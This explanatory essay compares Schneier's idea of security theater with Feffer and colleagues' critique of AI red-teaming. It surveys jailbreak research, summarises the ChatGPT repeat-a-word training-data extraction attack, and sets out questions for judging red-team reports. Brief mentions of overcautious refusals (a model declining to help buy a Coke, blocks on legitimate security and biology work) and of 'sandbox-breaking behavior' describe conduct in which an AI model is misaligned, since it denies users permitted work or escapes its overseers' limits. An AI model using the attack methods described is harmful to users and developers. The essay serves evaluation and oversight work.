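# Security theater and AI red-teaming: Bruce Schneier's idea and the charge made with it

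## What Schneier meant by security theater, and what red-teaming is

Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing for actual security. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, coined the term in 2003, and people soon applied it to the airport checkpoints that the United States expanded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Red-teaming is the practice of testing a plan or system by playing its adversary. Armies have done it for decades, computer security firms sell it, and AI developers now use it to look for harmful behavior in their models. In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University warned that AI red-teaming could become security theater. The charge seems odd at first, since a red team exists to find out whether protection works.

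### The definition in *Beyond Fear*

The term "security theater" comes from *Beyond Fear* (Schneier, 2003), a book for general readers built around the idea that all security means giving something up. In the opening chapter, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, Schneier defines security as "preventing adverse consequences from the intentional and unwarranted actions of others". Security therefore requires an attacker, and he calls protection against storms and slips on the stairs "safety". A countermeasure is any single thing people do or install to reduce a security risk, such as a door lock, a guard or the metallic thread in a banknote.

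Schneier expects a good countermeasure both to protect people and to make them feel protected, because constant fear defeats much of the purpose of protection. On page 38, he writes that "some countermeasures provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (transcribed in Popik's *Security Theater*, an entry on the history of the phrase). He calls these countermeasures security theater and describes them as "palliative at best". Theater is a narrower category than bad security because it has to make people feel safer, which a lock that everybody knows is broken does not do.

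For judging a countermeasure the book has five questions:

1. What assets are you trying to protect?
2. What are the risks to them?
3. How well does the measure reduce those risks?
4. What new risks does it create?
5. What does it cost, in money, convenience, privacy or freedom?

The answers help settle one more question, whether the reduction in risk is worth the new risks and the costs. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) later used the example of photo ID checks in office lobbies. The assets are the building and the people in it, and the risk is a visitor who means harm. The check fails on the third question because such a visitor can carry a genuine ID. The building therefore pays a guard, and visitors queue, for little more than the appearance of security.

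That third question is the hardest to answer. Schneier wants the answer to come from real situations and real attackers, and warns against relying on the manufacturer's literature or a politician's explanation. But he concedes that effectiveness is very hard to measure, because if no attack happens, the security may have worked or nobody may have tried.

### When theater is worth having

A few years later, Schneier saw some merit in security theater. While visiting friends and their new baby in hospital, he noticed that every newborn wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag, which set off an alarm if the baby passed the doors of the maternity ward. In his January 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater*, he calculated how rare infant abductions were. The United States had seen about 233 in 22 years, among about 88 million births, or roughly 1 in 375,000. Infant mortality was 1 in 145, so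 a baby was about 2,600 times likelier to die in infancy than to be abducted. The risk of abduction had also fallen well below the 22-year average, mostly because of education programs at hospitals. Even at that average, a perfect bracelet in every ward could have prevented only ten or eleven abductions a year.

Schneier concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to reassure mothers while staff took their babies away for tests. He called this theater and approved of it. The parents were more frightened than they needed to be, and a cheap bracelet brought their fear closer to the actual risk.

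He treated two other cases the same way. Drug makers introduced tamper-resistant packaging in the 1980s, after highly publicized poisonings. The packaging stops very little, because a poisoner can push a syringe through the seal, but it calmed a fear that was out of proportion to the minimal risk. After September 11, National Guard troops stood in US airports with unloaded guns and without the training to improve the screening. Schneier thought that posting them was probably right anyway, because it persuaded a nervous public to fly.

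The argument only works when people feel less safe than they are. Schneier added that theater is usually a bad bargain, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work of making anyone safer. He also noticed that the bracelets protect hospitals against lawsuits, whether or not they make babies safer, because a hospital can point to them in front of a jury if a baby does disappear.

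Some parents who commented under the essay disputed the example. One described a ward where the mother wore a matching tag that made an unpleasant noise if staff brought her the wrong child. Another said the tag had slipped off his baby's leg more than once. A bracelet might be theater against a kidnapper but work well against a mix-up (a matter of safety, in Schneier's vocabulary), so calling a measure theater means little without naming the threat.

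Schneier's definition of security theater is inconsistent. In 2007 he described it by the designer's purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In 2009 he described it by its effect, as measures that reassure people "without doing anything to actually improve their security". A bracelet that stops one kidnapper in ten could be theater in the 2007 sense but not in the 2009 sense. The 2009 definition is more useful because outsiders can seldom prove what a designer intended, and sincere people can produce theater without knowing it.

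### Who would notice

Schneier (2008) wrote in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that there are two ways to make people feel more secure. One is to make them actually more secure and hope they notice, and the other is to change only the feeling and hope they don't. He argued that people notice whether the feeling matches reality when they have enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion and emotion doesn't cloud their judgment too much.

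He compared a new kind of burglar alarm with a national antiterrorism system. Society finds out fairly soon whether the alarm works, because burglaries are common and anyone can follow the crime rate. But if no attacks happened before the antiterrorism system and none happen after it, nobody can tell whether it works. Terrorism is also frightening, so neither condition holds. *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (Schneier, 2008), another essay from the same year, lists what people can misjudge in a security decision, including how well the countermeasure works. People who overrate a countermeasure will use it where they shouldn't.

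That April, Schneier spoke on the subject at the RSA Conference, a large gathering of the security industry. The technology writer Peter Glaskowsky attended, and in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (2008) he welcomed the talk as a change of heart, though the essay on bracelets had made much the same case a year earlier. He also reported an objection from the audience that if theater calms people about a small threat and the threat then grows, they will stay calm and underestimate the danger. Glaskowsky illustrated how deep such calm can go with a moment from the talk. While describing tamper-evident packaging, Schneier opened a sealed bottle of water and did not notice the connection until Glaskowsky pointed it out.

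The objection seriously weakens the 2007 defense. The bracelet was acceptable because the risk was 1 in 375,000. If abductions became ten times as common, the bracelet would reassure parents just as much, and they would be slow to notice the change because few of them would hear of a case even then. Even if security theater is harmless at first, someone needs to keep checking the facts that justified it.

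In 2009 Schneier argued that security theater diverts money from more effective measures. Governments like to defend against what he calls movie-plot threats, which are overly specific attack scenarios such as terrorists with crop dusters or poison in the milk supply. Some of these plots are real and recent, which makes them more gripping. But the United States alone has about five million commercial buildings, and an attacker who finds one target or method blocked can switch to another. If screeners concentrate on shoes and liquids, the attacker hides a solid explosive somewhere else, and the money spent on screening is wasted. Schneier wanted to spend it on investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which work whatever the plot is. For example, the British police who arrested a group planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives did not need to guess the target or the method.

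The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who spent years examining airport screening, saw it differently. In *TSA*, testimony to a House committee, Roth (2015) also credited intelligence with stopping the liquid-explosives plot. But 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11 had been unknown to the intelligence agencies, and Roth concluded that nothing easily replaces the checkpoint. The two positions are compatible, since a country may need checkpoints and still have ones that don't work.

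These essays and the objection from the conference suggest three questions to ask about almost any protective measure: how much it reduces the risk, how much it reassures people and whom, and whether those people could notice if the reassurance exceeded the protection. The soldiers with empty guns barely reduced the risk but reassured many passengers, who couldn't tell how little protection they were getting because attacks on airliners are so rare.

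### Red-teaming

The name "red-teaming" comes from the war games of the Cold War, in which American officers on a red team played the Soviet side against a blue team playing their own. This was useful because the red team's job was to win as the enemy, whereas planners tend to imagine an opponent who behaves as the plan requires. People in computer security adopted the practice, and their red teams break into an organization's systems with its permission.

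A penetration test is similar to a red-team exercise. The testers typically get a list of systems and a period agreed in advance, and they report the weaknesses they find. A red team more often gets a goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and chooses its own method, which may involve exploiting a software flaw, deceiving an employee or entering through an unlocked door. Usually few of the defenders know about a red-team exercise, so it also tests whether they detect the intruders and how they respond. People use the two terms loosely, though.

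Either kind of exercise needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, with what resources, and to cause what harm. A bank worried about a bored teenager should hire different testers, and give them a different amount of time, than a bank worried about a foreign intelligence service. The threat model also determines how much a good result shows, because holding off an amateur for an afternoon is weak evidence that the system would hold off a professional with a year to spend.

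In AI red-teaming, the target is a model or a product built on one, and the attack is often just text. Testers try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, reveal private data or insult the person using it. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent is called a jailbreak. If a model can act, by running code or sending email, testers may also try to trick it into harmful actions. The developer then usually summarizes the work in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Most readers will see only the system card's account of the testing.

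Success is less clearly defined in AI red-teaming than in the older kind. A tester who set out to reach the payroll records either reached them or didn't. AI testers have to judge whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous or a joke is hateful, and the same model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

### The airport tests of 2015

Undercover tests at the airport checkpoints that had made Schneier's phrase famous showed how a red team can expose security theater. Testers posing as passengers tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials with knowledge of the findings who spoke to ABC News. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that one tester set off the metal detector, and the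 screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

That is a failure rate of just under 96%, which most accounts round to 95%. Seventy attempts is a small sample, but if they were independent, a true rate below about 88% would be hard to reconcile with the result. The count became public through a leak. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, would not confirm it and called the results classified, as NPR's *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015) reported. Other officials confirmed it to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*. Thune and Nelson, the two senators who led the committee overseeing the agency, publicly used the same numbers in *Joint Thune and Nelson Statement on TSA Checkpoint Test Failure*.

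Accounts differ on who the testers were. ABC called them "Red Teams". In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had described the agency's red-team testers to Congress as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things that no actual terrorist could. If such people had run the 2015 tests, the screeners would have had an excuse. But Roth, speaking that November about what appears to be the same round, told Congress that the testers were auditors from his own office "without any special knowledge or training". Screeners who miss a bomb on such an auditor will miss one on almost anybody. The results were consistent at every airport, though Roth put the number of airports at eight, while ABC had written of dozens.

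In 2008 Schneier argued that screening only needs to be good enough, not perfect, because no terrorist will base a plot on a gun that has a decent chance of getting him arrested at the checkpoint. But screeners in the later tests missed 95% of weapons, and at that rate, Schneier (2015) wrote in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, "you can build a plot around sneaking something past the TSA". Some simple arithmetic supports his point. If screeners catch half of all weapons, four armed hijackers will all get through about 6% of the time. At the rate in the tests, all four will get through about 84% of the time.

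The tests also gave the department 70 staged attacks by which to judge the checkpoints. Schneier had found in 2008 that real attacks on airliners were too rare for passengers to judge them that way.

Johnson moved the TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, to another post. He ordered new screening procedures, training for every officer and a retest of the equipment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*, and he kept the covert tests going. Roth (2016) called the agency's response significant, unlike its response to earlier rounds of tests. In 2014, the inspector general's office tested the screening of checked baggage and found no improvement since its 2009 review, although that review had reported the weaknesses and the TSA had since spent more than $550 million. Covert checkpoint tests in 2017 reportedly went about as badly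 as those in 2015. The TSA again released no failure rate, so passengers could not tell whether the screening had improved.

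## What Feffer and colleagues found in 2024

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made red-teaming part of US policy on AI. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for AI red-teaming. It also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order and asked whether the practice was defined clearly enough to base rules on.

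*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, and that the flaws they look for include harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behavior, "limitations" and risks of misuse. Almost any test of an AI system could fit this definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that the definition doesn't require an adversarial attack, which is central to most definitions of red-teaming in computer security. The day after Biden signed the order, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) reported that in AI the term had come to include any program that lets users try prompts and see which ones produce bad results.

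Feffer and colleagues argued that the definition did not settle which flaws red-teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part, how testers should report their findings, or whether red-teaming is enough to judge a model safe. They asked whether it was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes".

The rest of the order was somewhat more specific. Until NIST's guidelines were ready, a company had to report any red-team results on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. But this covered only tests the company chose to run, so a company that had never tested for biological weapons had nothing to report on them. The results also went to the government, which had no duty under that clause to publish them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House,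 *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Developers had taken up red-teaming before the order, though, and the problem of defining it did not depend on the order.

### Six exercises

Feffer and colleagues began with six publicly documented exercises. Microsoft had tested Bing Chat, OpenAI had tested GPT-4, DeepMind had tested Gopher, and Anthropic had tested Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, where attendees attacked a variety of models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. The team then surveyed 104 research papers, analyzed the public comments NIST had received on its tasks under the order, and held a workshop with experts from research, industry and policy.

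The exercises had little in common besides the name. Anthropic's work on Claude 2 concentrated on national security, while other exercises looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Microsoft and OpenAI worked in several rounds and used early results to decide what to examine next, but the other exercises had only one. DeepMind had a language model generate the attacks on Gopher. The people who attacked Claude 1 had limited time, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues thought some of Microsoft's early "red-teaming" of Bing Chat looked more like open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do.

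All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release a model. Feffer and colleagues suspected a conflict of interest. A company's own team will probably never recommend blocking the company's product, and an outside team that might do so usually has no power to enforce the recommendation.

The absence of blocked releases is weaker evidence than it seems. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for reports and news stories, and companies seldom publicize models they shelve. If a red team had persuaded a developer to abandon a model in 2022, the search might well have found no trace of it. The attendees at DEF CON also had no say over any company's releases. Feffer and colleagues acknowledged that six publicly reported cases could not represent everything companies do.

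Their findings on disclosure are stronger, since they concern what the public could see. Examples of harmful output were available for three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from the Claude 1 exercise, while OpenAI and DeepMind published only some of theirs. The public got no specific examples from the other three, on the grounds that the findings were "too sensitive". That is a reasonable ground for withholding a recipe for a weapon, but a poor one for not saying which areas the testers never examined. Feffer and colleagues wanted developers to disclose at least those areas.

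None of the six accounts gave the full monetary cost of the testing. Some reported what crowd workers earned per hour, and two mentioned six or seven months of testing before release. Feffer and colleagues thought costs were fairly safe to publish, and that outsiders needed them to judge whether they could afford to run such tests.

Developers were also often vague about fixes. DeepMind's researchers were an exception. They described specific remedies for Gopher, such as further training to penalize the bad outputs, although some of their proposals were untested. The Claude 1 exercise produced better evidence of which protections worked. Attackers had a harder time against models trained on human feedback, and against models that generated several answers and discarded the worse ones. Feffer and colleagues warned that when a developer doesn't describe its fixes, red-teaming could become an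 "approval-stamping process", in which the company cites the testing as an assurance and nobody outside learns what changed.

### The survey of 104 papers

For the survey, Feffer and colleagues searched research databases for "red-teaming", "AI red-teaming", "jailbreak" and "LLM jailbreak", and added some papers they already knew or found through references. They sorted the papers by method and by type of risk.

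In the method Feffer and colleagues called brute force, people write prompts and judge the answers by hand. In brute force with AI, a model does some of that work and might generate thousands of test prompts. An algorithmic search starts with one prompt and keeps changing it until the target's safeguards fail. A targeted attack aims at a particular weak point, such as the model's poor training in a rarely used language or the data a company uses to tune it.

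The types of risk need more explanation. A dissentive risk is one whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Whether an output is harmful then depends on the context, since a historian may need to quote a slur. A consentive risk is one that people agree is unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues also put insecure computer code and material for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) in the consentive group. An earlier version of their paper called the two types subjective and objective. They counted the papers as follows:

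| Type of risk | Brute force | Brute force with AI | Algorithmic search | Targeted attack | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | 15 | 23 | 12 | 19 | **69** |
| Consentive | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | **19** |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | **14** |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| **All papers** | **20** | **42** | **14** | **28** | **104** |

The two papers under "neither" propose methods in which testers define the harms from scratch for each system.

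Feffer and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they wrote that researchers had described all of these approaches as red-teaming. Two of their four search terms were about jailbreaks, and they explain in a footnote that they included such papers because the techniques are similar in spirit to those of red teams. Some of the variety therefore comes from the search. But the papers also assumed different attackers, which matters more. Perez and colleagues assumed someone who can only type prompts, while Rando and Tramèr assumed someone who can poison the training data. Calling a model "red-teamed" therefore means little unless the threat model is also stated.

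About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, which Feffer and colleagues considered a mistake. They argued that researchers were putting too much effort into outputs that might be acceptable in context, and that this drew attention away from harms that are never acceptable. Efforts to suppress disputed content can also make a model too cautious. They cited an example from Röttger and colleagues, in which a model refused to help with buying a can of Coke.

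The count doesn't support the complaint. The number of papers is a poor measure of effort, and nobody can say that 69 is too many without some idea how much work each risk deserves. The search terms also favored dissentive risks. People who write about jailbreaks usually test whether a model will answer forbidden questions, while people who study data leaks often use other words, such as "extraction" or "privacy", so a search for "red-teaming" could easily miss their papers.

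The categories also have problems. Feffer and colleagues classed instructions for building a bomb as dissentive because the answer may be admissible in some contexts. A paper on bomb-making instructions therefore counts toward the supposed excess, even though many people would want developers to test for them. Phishing material is classed as consentive, yet companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training. Work on one type of risk can also help with the other, since a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal to discuss explosives may well get past its refusal to write a phishing email.

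Feffer and colleagues made a stronger point when they asked whose values decide what counts as harm. Huang and colleagues, for instance, had built a test around Chinese values, while Weidinger and colleagues cautioned that other tests may reflect the values of the English-speaking or Western world. Testers who look for a disputed harm have to take a side, and readers need to know which side they took.

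### The comments to NIST

In December 2023 NIST asked the public for advice on its tasks under the order, including the red-teaming guidelines. Individuals and civil society groups sent the most comments, followed by companies. Many of the individuals were angry that developers had trained AI on artists' work without consent, and some small companies pitched their own products. The comments show what some of the organizations that use the term "red-teaming" thought of it, but they aren't a representative sample of opinion on it.

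Many companies and civil society groups agreed that the order's definition was vague. Google wrote that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". Google's comment supports Feffer and colleagues more strongly than another academic's criticism would, because Google owns DeepMind, which ran one of the six exercises. But commenters who wanted a standard definition proposed ones that did not always match. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that red-team prompts look like ordinary language, a definition that would exclude the strings of seemingly random characters that some algorithmic searches produce.

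Commenters including OpenAI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of a whole system, including the interface and the data connected to it. OpenAI said it retested ChatGPT when the interface changed, even if the model stayed the same. A good test result for a model therefore may not hold for a product built on it.

The commenters disagreed about how far to involve outsiders in red-teaming. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to assess feasibility. Intel preferred to start with technical experts and professional red-teamers and bring in other specialists as needed. Mozilla wanted independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked for teams that included skilled jailbreakers and people representative of a system's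 expected users.

Google also argued that developers need not publish many of the flaws they find, unless users have to act or an exploit has already affected them. This convention comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw before the repair is ready helps attackers more than users. But if developers of AI models publish neither the flaws nor the areas they tested, customers cannot tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one, a problem Feffer and colleagues had already seen in the six cases.

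### What OpenAI did about a leak

The survey also found that after researchers reported flaws, developers' public responses were mostly muted and most of the flaws persisted. Feffer and colleagues described one case as a rare exception.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that ChatGPT would sometimes reproduce its training data word for word if a user asked it to repeat a single word forever. One reply contained a real email address and phone number. In a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers said several megabytes of data cost about $200 to extract. They estimated that people had used the model for over a billion hours, apparently without anyone noticing how readily it leaked training data. The best existing tests would also have missed the problem, because the training that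 made ChatGPT a polite assistant had hidden it almost completely. The researchers worried that it is hard to tell a safe model from one that only appears safe.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, 2023, and published on November 28, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. According to Feffer and colleagues, it was only after publication that OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it.

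News reports from the time conflict with that account. When a reporter tried the prompt for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused it, and the researchers had written that OpenAI had already patched the flaw. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported, citing the paper, that the fix followed work with OpenAI. ChatGPT did begin to flag such requests as violations, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. But Chakravarti (2023) noted in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word* that OpenAI's rules, last updated in March, did not specifically mention repeating words. OpenAI seems to have acted sooner than Feffer and colleagues thought, and to have enforced a rule it had not spelled out.

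The fix was also narrow. In their blog post, the researchers distinguished a vulnerability (the underlying flaw) from an exploit (one way of using it). Blocking requests to repeat a word leaves the memorized data in the model, and a different prompt might extract it. Schneier had made much the same objection to screening for liquids at airports.

### The charge of security theater

In the final version of their paper, published in October 2024, Feffer and colleagues concluded that gestures toward red-teaming (based on its public definitions) "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater". They were criticizing the habit of presenting red-teaming as a cure for everything. They did not accuse red teams of staging a show, and by writing "verge on" they stopped short of fully accusing even the people who oversell red-teaming.

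Feffer and colleagues were harsher in the paper's introduction, where they wrote that the public framing of red-teaming "serves more to assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to solve anything. Theater, in Schneier's sense, has to reassure somebody, and they had little evidence that this framing does. The six cases and the 104 papers concern what testers did and disclosed, and the study did not measure whether regulators or customers felt safer as a result. The organizations that complained to NIST about vague definitions do not sound reassured.

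Feffer and colleagues cited, for the term "security theater," a 2014 article by Levenson in *The Atlantic* about the TSA, and their reference list contains nothing by Schneier. They used the term in its popular sense, as an insult for protection that is mostly show, and did not apply Schneier's questions about risk and reassurance to the exercises they studied. Their strongest evidence showed how little an outsider could check about those exercises.

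They also made two large concessions. In all six cases, red-teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues called such tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient". With that record, red-teaming does more for security than a guard with an unloaded gun. They also allowed that companies may use red-teaming and other methods effectively "behind closed doors", since their own conclusions rested on what companies had disclosed. But customers cannot confirm whether companies do so. Feffer and colleagues therefore drew up a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, and proposed a minimum that every published report should contain.

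## How to judge a published red-team exercise

Feffer and colleagues wrote their question bank for teams planning an exercise, but a reader can also use it to judge a finished one. The questions range from the choices a developer makes before testing to what it does with the results. Feffer and colleagues left a scoring method to future work, but a reader can simply mark each question as answered, partly answered or unanswered. An unanswered question doesn't prove that the developer tested badly, but a reader can't give the developer credit for undescribed work.

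### Before the testing

A reader should first find out which version of the model the team attacked and which safeguards it had. Developers often release one model in several forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and organizations in those fields have to apply for it. A test of Mythos shows what the model can do for someone with approved access, but not whether Fable's safeguards withstand attack.

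The threat model is the next thing to check. A team may want to illustrate a few possible flaws, search widely for many, or measure one particular danger, and each aim supports a different conclusion. If a wide search finds nothing about weapons, the team may not have tested for them. Feffer and colleagues also ask why the team chose one danger over others and how much risk the developer would accept. A threat model fails if it gives the target only as "harmful" behavior and describes no attacker.

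The team should also decide in advance what will count as success, because a team that decides afterwards can call almost any result a good one. This is difficult when harmful and legitimate requests look the same. Anthropic planned for the earlier Fable 5 to block penetration testing and exploit development, although security professionals do both every day and differ from criminals only in having authorization. Testers can easily check whether such a block worked, but a reply that gets past it isn't necessarily dangerous, so the number of failed blocks doesn't show how many replies were harmful.

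The choice of testers affects the results. Experts can tell whether chemistry instructions would work, but the developer usually selects them, and weapons specialists will mostly find problems with weapons. Crowdworkers are cheaper and more varied, though few can judge a technical answer. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, admitted that they did not know whether their crowdworkers could evaluate instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Language models can write far more attacks than people can, but software then usually judges the replies. Software trained on a collection of offensive conversations will mainly recognize the kinds of offense in that collection.

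Developers must also choose between their own staff, who know the system well but have a conflict of interest, and outsiders, who usually lack the power to stop a release. Feffer and colleagues suggested a mixed team, provided that the company discloses what the team recommended and how the company responded. If a report mentions "external experts" but not who they were or what they advised, a reader has little reason to trust the exercise more than an internal one.

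### During the testing

Time is the easiest resource to compare. Crowdworkers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described six or seven months of testing before release, with handpicked experts among the testers.

The crowd may have worked more hours in total than a single expert would. The 38,961 attacks in the study by Ganguli and colleagues came in sets of five. At half an hour per set, they took nearly 4,000 hours, while one expert working full time for six months puts in about 1,000. But the crowd's hours were split among 324 people. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, working roughly 60 hours each, and the rest averaged about three hours.

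The pay also discouraged persistence. Most of the workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by finishing quickly. Some reused one sentence with a different word filled in each time. Salaried experts can spend a week on an attack that may fail, which is closer to how a determined attacker works. A reader should ask how long one person could spend on one attack, as well as the team's total hours.

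Access matters because a failed attack can mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model didn't know the answer. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, suggested in 2025 that tests of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. If both versions fail at the same task, the test doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic could make a similar comparison by running the same attacks on Fable and Mythos, though Mythos has some safeguards too.

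Instructions to testers can be open or specific. Ganguli and colleagues told their workers to make the AI "behave badly", offered a short list of example topics and left "harmful" undefined. The workers tried things the researchers had not expected, including subtle ways of getting misinformation. But nobody asked a model to write malicious code, although the training data included Python code. The researchers could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions but chose not to because they wanted to leave room for creativity. More specific instructions would have covered these attacks, at the risk of confining testers to dangers the developer already had in mind. Ganguli and colleagues thought a combination of open and specific instructions might work best.

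A report should also name any automated tools the testers used and explain why they used them. When tools work badly, the model may seem safer than it is, because the testers fail where a better-equipped attacker could succeed.

### After the testing

A count of successful attacks depends on who judges them. The crowdworkers rated their own attempts and judged about 35% successful. Ganguli and colleagues then had three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to a yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Without such a check, a published success rate could largely reflect who did the rating.

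Developers should then explain what they fixed and whether they repeated the attacks. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic called the new safeguards just as robust. Anthropic may well be right, since the older filters could have stopped many harmless requests, but a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. Readers should look for results from running the same attacks on both versions, because only that test can separate the two explanations.

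Publishing attacks lets other researchers study them and build defenses, but it also gives them to people who want to cause harm. Ganguli and colleagues recognized that somebody could use their data to train a more harmful model, but they published it, after filtering out possible personal information, because they expected the benefit to research to outweigh that risk. The risk would outweigh the benefit for a method of getting a model's help with a biological weapon, though the developer could still publish the number of attempts and its reason for withholding the rest.

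Announcements often leave out even that much, so readers who stop there can miss unfavorable results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that testers had found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of request. CyberScoop pointed out that the company did not specify whether testers had found partial ones. SC Media reported that the system card disclosed two jailbreaks that each worked on a particular task. Participants in a public bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws, had found them.

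Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the repairs. Feffer and colleagues ask who will make them, how the developer will measure whether they work, and what happens if nobody makes them. A promise of "further mitigations" without a name or a date leaves these questions unanswered.

For readers without time for the whole bank, Feffer and colleagues set a minimum of four items for any published report:

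1. the resources the exercise used;
2. whether it succeeded, judged by goals and measures set beforehand;
3. what the developer did to reduce the risks it found;
4. any other relevant or later evaluation of the same system.

Ganguli and colleagues showed the value of the fourth item. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, a model had seemed safer when its prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, but it did no better than an ordinary model against live attackers. The minimum doesn't explicitly include the threat model or the areas nobody tested, so a company could report all four items for a test of rude language and leave readers to assume that the test had covered weapons.

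### Two Anthropic exercises compared

The same company published the 2022 crowdworker study and, four years later, the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The main exercise considered here from the 2026 card concerned biological threats. Participants worked on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

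This was closer to measuring what the model can do than to attacking its safeguards. CSET noted that people often call both "red-teaming", which is another reason to check what a team was trying to find out.

The marks for 2026 are based on Mowshowitz's outline of the card and quotations from it, Anthropic's launch announcement, and Pogorelec's news report. "Unanswered" in that column means that none of these three sources contains an answer, though the full card may.

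| Question | 2022 crowdworker study | 2026 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and safeguards? | **Answered:** three sizes of model, each in four versions | **Answered:** Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards |
| What threat model? | **Partly:** harmful replies in general, no particular attacker | **Partly:** biological threats, but not the attacker's resources |
| What counts as success? | **Partly:** a five-point rating, with "harmful" undefined | **Partly:** scores from graders, but no clear score that would trigger stricter rules |
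| Who tested? | **Answered:** 324 US crowdworkers | **Partly:** 16 participants per scenario, some of them phage experts; METR and the UK AI Security Institute ran separate tests |
| How much time and money? | **Partly:** pay rates and pace, but no total cost | **Partly:** 16 hours, no cost |
| What access and tools? | **Answered:** a chat window with two replies to choose from at each turn | **Partly:** Mythos 5.2 with tools, some of which caused trouble |
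| What instructions? | **Answered:** published with the study | **Unanswered** |
| What did they find? | **Answered:** 38,961 attacks, with ratings | **Partly:** scores and a summary of the model's weaknesses |
| What did the developer fix? | **Answered:** it used the attacks to train safer versions | **Partly:** Fable blocks most biology research tasks, with no stated link to this exercise |
| Did it retest? | **Answered:** crowdworkers attacked the safer versions too | **Partly:** Anthropic calls the safeguards as robust as before, without test results |
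| What did it withhold, and why? | **Partly:** possible personal data, for privacy; also attacks that staff had found, which it meant to document later | **Unanswered** |
| Who was accountable? | **Partly:** the researchers made the fixes themselves | **Partly:** Anthropic decides whether a model crosses a risk threshold |

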